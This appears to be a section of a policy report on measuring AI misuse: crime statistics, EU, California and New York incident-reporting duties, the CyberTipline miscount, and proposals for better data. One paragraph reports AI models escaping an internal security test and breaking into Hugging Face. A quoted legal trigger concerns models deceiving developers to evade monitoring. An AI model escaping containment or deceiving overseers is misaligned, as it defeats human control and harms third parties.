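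Forums cover a wider range of crime and show which tools offenders try and what they complain about. Hughes and colleagues concluded that, by mid-2026, AI had not seriously disrupted the hacking side of low-level cybercrime. It saved time for people who could already program but did little for beginners. The researchers looked only at open forums, which leave out invitation-only groups and probably most state hackers. People may also keep a profitable method to themselves. The researchers reply that a useful method would have led to tutorials and products for sale, and they found few. That scarcity is decent evidence against widespread uplift among ordinary cybercriminals, but only weak evidence about a small group of skilled attackers. Researchers also can't convert a count of threads into a number of operations.

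Victims' complaints can involve any model, including one run on a private machine. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers 1,008,597 complaints about internet crime, with losses of $20.9 billion. Of these complaints, 22,364 (about 2%) mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million (about 4% of the total). The share varies a lot by type of crime.

| Type of crime | All complaints | Complaints mentioning AI | Share |
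|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% |
| Romance and confidence scams | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | 16 | 0.4% |

Victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI, because they see only the result. A fluent email could come from a person or a model, and a fake voice works best on someone who doesn't suspect it. In a ransomware attack, the criminals may have used AI to write the malware or find a way in before the victim noticed anything. The low shares for phishing and ransomware may therefore reflect how little victims can see of the criminals' methods.

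The FBI similarly infers from investment fraud losses that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $632 million of the more than $8 billion lost. The inference is plausible, but the gap would also exist if most investment scams used no AI.

The FBI's figures can also overstate AI-enabled crime. The FBI applies its AI label to any complaint that refers to AI, which could include one about a fake "AI trading" product that involved no AI, so the 22,364 complaints are not a strict lower bound on AI-enabled crime. The $893 million in losses doesn't measure how much AI added to scammers' takings, because it includes money they would have taken without AI. The FBI didn't record mentions of AI in 2023 or 2024, so its figures don't yet show a trend. If the 2026 number is higher, part of the rise could come from victims who have learned to suspect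 AI.

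## Incident-reporting duties and information sharing

The FBI can count only what victims report, and AI companies decide which cases to publish. A legal duty to report incidents removes some of the companies' choice. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted such a duty for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own reporting laws.

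### The EU's two duties

The EU AI Act requires two groups of companies to report a "serious incident". The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

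Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that filters job applications or scores people's credit. A provider must tell the national authorities as soon as it finds that its system caused or probably caused an incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed the requirements for high-risk systems but not the incident-reporting duty in Article 73. As Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, the duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but the requirements don't start until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*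 (2026) shows that most of Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, was also postponed. The duty may therefore produce few reports until the remaining rules on whom it covers take effect.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, was due to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. It announced a draft that September in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) and took comments until November. The Commission still listed the guidance as in preparation when it proposed the amendments, and doesn't appear to have finalized it since.

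Article 55(1)(c) matters more for misuse because it covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. Their providers must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. This duty has applied since August 2025, but for models released earlier, providers have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

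The Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act, turns "undue delay" into deadlines. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists those in its Commitment 9:

| Type of incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
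| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

The provider then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It may group similar incidents together, so there could be fewer reports than incidents. In April 2026, the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon but not Meta, DeepSeek or Moonshot. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act itself.

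The first public tests of Article 55 involved misbehavior by models rather than misuse by people. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for open-weight models. OpenAI told the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

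*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected. The Commission probably wouldn't have needed to ask if the incident-reporting duty had already given it a reliable count.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models, to report any "critical safety incident". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote its four triggers:

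- Someone gets unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

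A single incident counts as "catastrophic" only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

The developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports. For models below the frontier, the law only encourages developers to report. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, all these reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information, which may be all that outsiders learn about the incidents.

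New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of a critical safety incident. An earlier version would have set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 is narrower than what California's advisers proposed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a system for reporting adverse events so that officials could understand the harms that arise as people use AI. After the Hugging Face break-in, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) called for stronger information-sharing requirements.

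### Whether the hotel Wi-Fi case would count

Anthropic uses the name GTG-20006 for suspected Russian spies who attacked hotel Wi-Fi companies. Their operation was more serious than most published cases, so if the law doesn't require Anthropic to report it, the law will rarely require reports on less serious misuse, such as romance scams.

| Duty | Would Anthropic have to report it? | Main reason |
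|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Almost certainly not | Hacking with a general-purpose model isn't one of the listed high-risk uses |
| EU, Article 55(1)(c) | Possibly | It depends on who was harmed, where and how badly |
| California, SB 53 | Almost certainly not | None of the four triggers fits |
| New York, RAISE Act | Almost certainly not | It has the same triggers as SB 53 |

The spies probably didn't disrupt critical infrastructure, which would be a serious incident reportable under Article 55, since espionage works best when nobody notices it. But if they stole the data of hotel guests in the EU, that could breach rules that protect fundamental rights. The Code's five-day deadline for cyberattacks also suggests that its drafters expected reports about hacking. Even so, a voluntary code can't widen the Act's definition of a serious incident, and Anthropic could reasonably argue either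 that it had to report the spying or that it didn't.

It is clearer that California's SB 53 would not require a report. The spies' AI agents rebuilt malware to get past security products, which is a kind of deception, but the law covers deception only when a model deceives its own developer. Nobody stole Claude's weights, and there is no evidence of deaths or of damage near $1 billion.

Anthropic therefore published a case that California law probably did not require it to report. A count of critical safety incidents would be almost no help in estimating the number of malicious operations, because most operations fall far below the law's threshold for harm. The EU's count would be broader but would still omit most scams and nearly all failed propaganda.

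These duties also start only when a company learns of an incident, so a company that looks less carefully will have less to report. They can increase the share of detected cases that the company discloses to others, but they don't increase the share it detects.

Misuse of a downloaded model would rarely lead to a report. The developers of the most advanced open-weight models have to report serious incidents they know about, but they don't have logs of how downloaded copies are used, so they would usually learn of an incident from the police, a victim or the news.

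Confidentiality makes the reports harder to use even when companies file them. Researchers won't be able to match California's anonymized totals with published case studies, so they won't know whether ten incidents in a yearly summary are new or already counted.

### The CyberTipline

The United States has much longer experience with mandatory reporting of child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires American companies that become aware of suspected material to report it to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) has run since 1998. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Just over 300 companies sent reports, and five of them sent more than three quarters of the total.

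In 2024, Congress extended the reporting requirement to child sex trafficking and to online enticement, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes. Reports of trafficking rose by 323% in 2025 and reports of enticement by 158%. NCMEC credits the new law with giving a more realistic picture of trafficking. This is good evidence that a duty to report can bring hidden offenses into the records, but it also means that the increase in reports doesn't show how much trafficking itself grew.

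The AI figures were much more misleading. In July 2025, the *New York Times* reported that the CyberTipline had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. The headline described AI-generated abuse images as flooding the internet, and a press release for a US Senate bill cited the article. About 380,000 of those reports came from Amazon. Bloomberg revealed six months later, in January 2026, that Amazon had filed them after scanning its models' training data for known abuse images. Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

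In all of 2025, NCMEC recorded 1.5 million reports with a link to AI, about 1.1 million of them from Amazon's scans. Amazon later had people review all 1,098,047 of its reports and retracted the 99.60% that were false positives, leaving 4,376 that were real abuse material. Amazon had deliberately set its scanner to flag even loose matches, and real matches were so rare that false alarms far outnumbered them, much as in the earlier hypothetical example of malicious accounts.

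Excluding Amazon's scans, NCMEC counts more than 182,000 reports in which offenders possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. This figure is a far better indicator of misuse than 1.5 million, but we can't safely compare it with the 67,000 for 2024. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports that year, which would be almost half of the total if it also marked those as AI-related.

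The reporting form contributed to the confusion. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn criticizes its single checkbox labeled "Generative AI". A company might tick it for a newly generated image, a text prompt asking for one, a known image uploaded to a chatbot, or a known image in training data. Pfefferkorn argues that NCMEC had known about this ambiguity for at least a year and should have changed the form.

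NCMEC replied that it had begun a multi-year overhaul to allow more detailed reports, but that companies largely decide what information to provide. Amazon's reports had included neither the suspect file nor its digital fingerprint. More checkboxes would have separated training data from offenders' images, but they wouldn't have exposed the false matches, which took human review.

NCMEC publishes figures for each company, so readers could see that Amazon stood out. Because California's summaries are anonymized, readers could easily mistake a similar jump caused by one developer's new detector for a rise across the industry.

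### Proposals for a better measure

Public incident databases can fill one gap that reporting duties leave, because they can record cases that no provider has reported. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw largely on news stories, so they can include misuse of a downloaded model. But journalists hear about few cases and prefer unusual ones. The databases also differ in what they count, since the AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm. Sidhu and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. Databases are best for finding cases that companies left out and for setting a minimum estimate of misuse.

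A second proposal is to collect near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but didn't. American pilots can report close calls to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. Regulators generally don't penalize pilots for unintentional violations they report promptly. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. A similar system could collect refused requests and failed attacks, which rarely appear in other statistics. Protection from penalties would also give companies less reason to keep embarrassing cases quiet.

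Such reports still wouldn't give a total. NASA warns that its voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is. AI companies would also have to agree on what to count, since one service may refuse thousands of suspicious requests for every real attack it stops. Commitment 9 already asks for data on near misses, but only those connected to a serious incident. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would go further, since three of the four reporting triggers in its July 2026 version require no harm, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

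Companies could also combine their records through a government-backed exchange. A model provider sees prompts, a cloud company sees who rents its servers, and a security firm sees malware on victims' computers. Linking these records could show when several reports describe the same operation, which would reduce double counting. It could also help identify operations that spread their work across several services.

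With good matching, an exchange could even estimate how many operations everyone missed, using a method that biologists developed to count animals:

**estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) / cases on both lists**

Suppose one company detects 200 operations, another detects 150, and 30 are on both lists. The second company detected 30 of the 200 operations on the first company's list, so it probably detects about 15% of all operations. The estimated total is therefore 200 × 150 / 30, or 1,000 operations, although the companies have found only 320 between them.

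This method works only if getting caught by one company doesn't affect the chance of getting caught by the other. But OpenAI and Anthropic give each other tips. If tips raised the overlap to 60 operations, with the same list lengths, the estimate would fall to 500. Clumsy offenders are also more likely to end up on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. Operations that use only private machines can't appear on either list, so the method can't count them.

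Existing agreements fall well short of this. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. This can help a company find an actor that another has already caught, but the agreement doesn't commit members to publish comparable counts. In November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google or Meta, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines.

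Outside audits would address a different weakness, which is that nobody can check a company's figures. Uuk summarizes an open letter arguing that the most demanding EU rules rely on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify it. Auditors could review a random sample of accounts for misuse, measure how often the company's detectors err, and check that it counts cases the same way each year. Of the four proposals, audits would most improve estimates of common misuse on hosted models, though not of rare and dangerous kinds.

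But auditors would need access to private conversations and would have to stay independent of the companies that pay them. The FRONTIER Act would require a federal watchdog to report on this every year.

Europe may not need a new law for some of this. The AI Office can already demand information from providers of general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine providers that don't comply up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office could ask each provider for the number of malicious operations it confirmed, the number of active accounts, and any changes it made to its detectors during the year.
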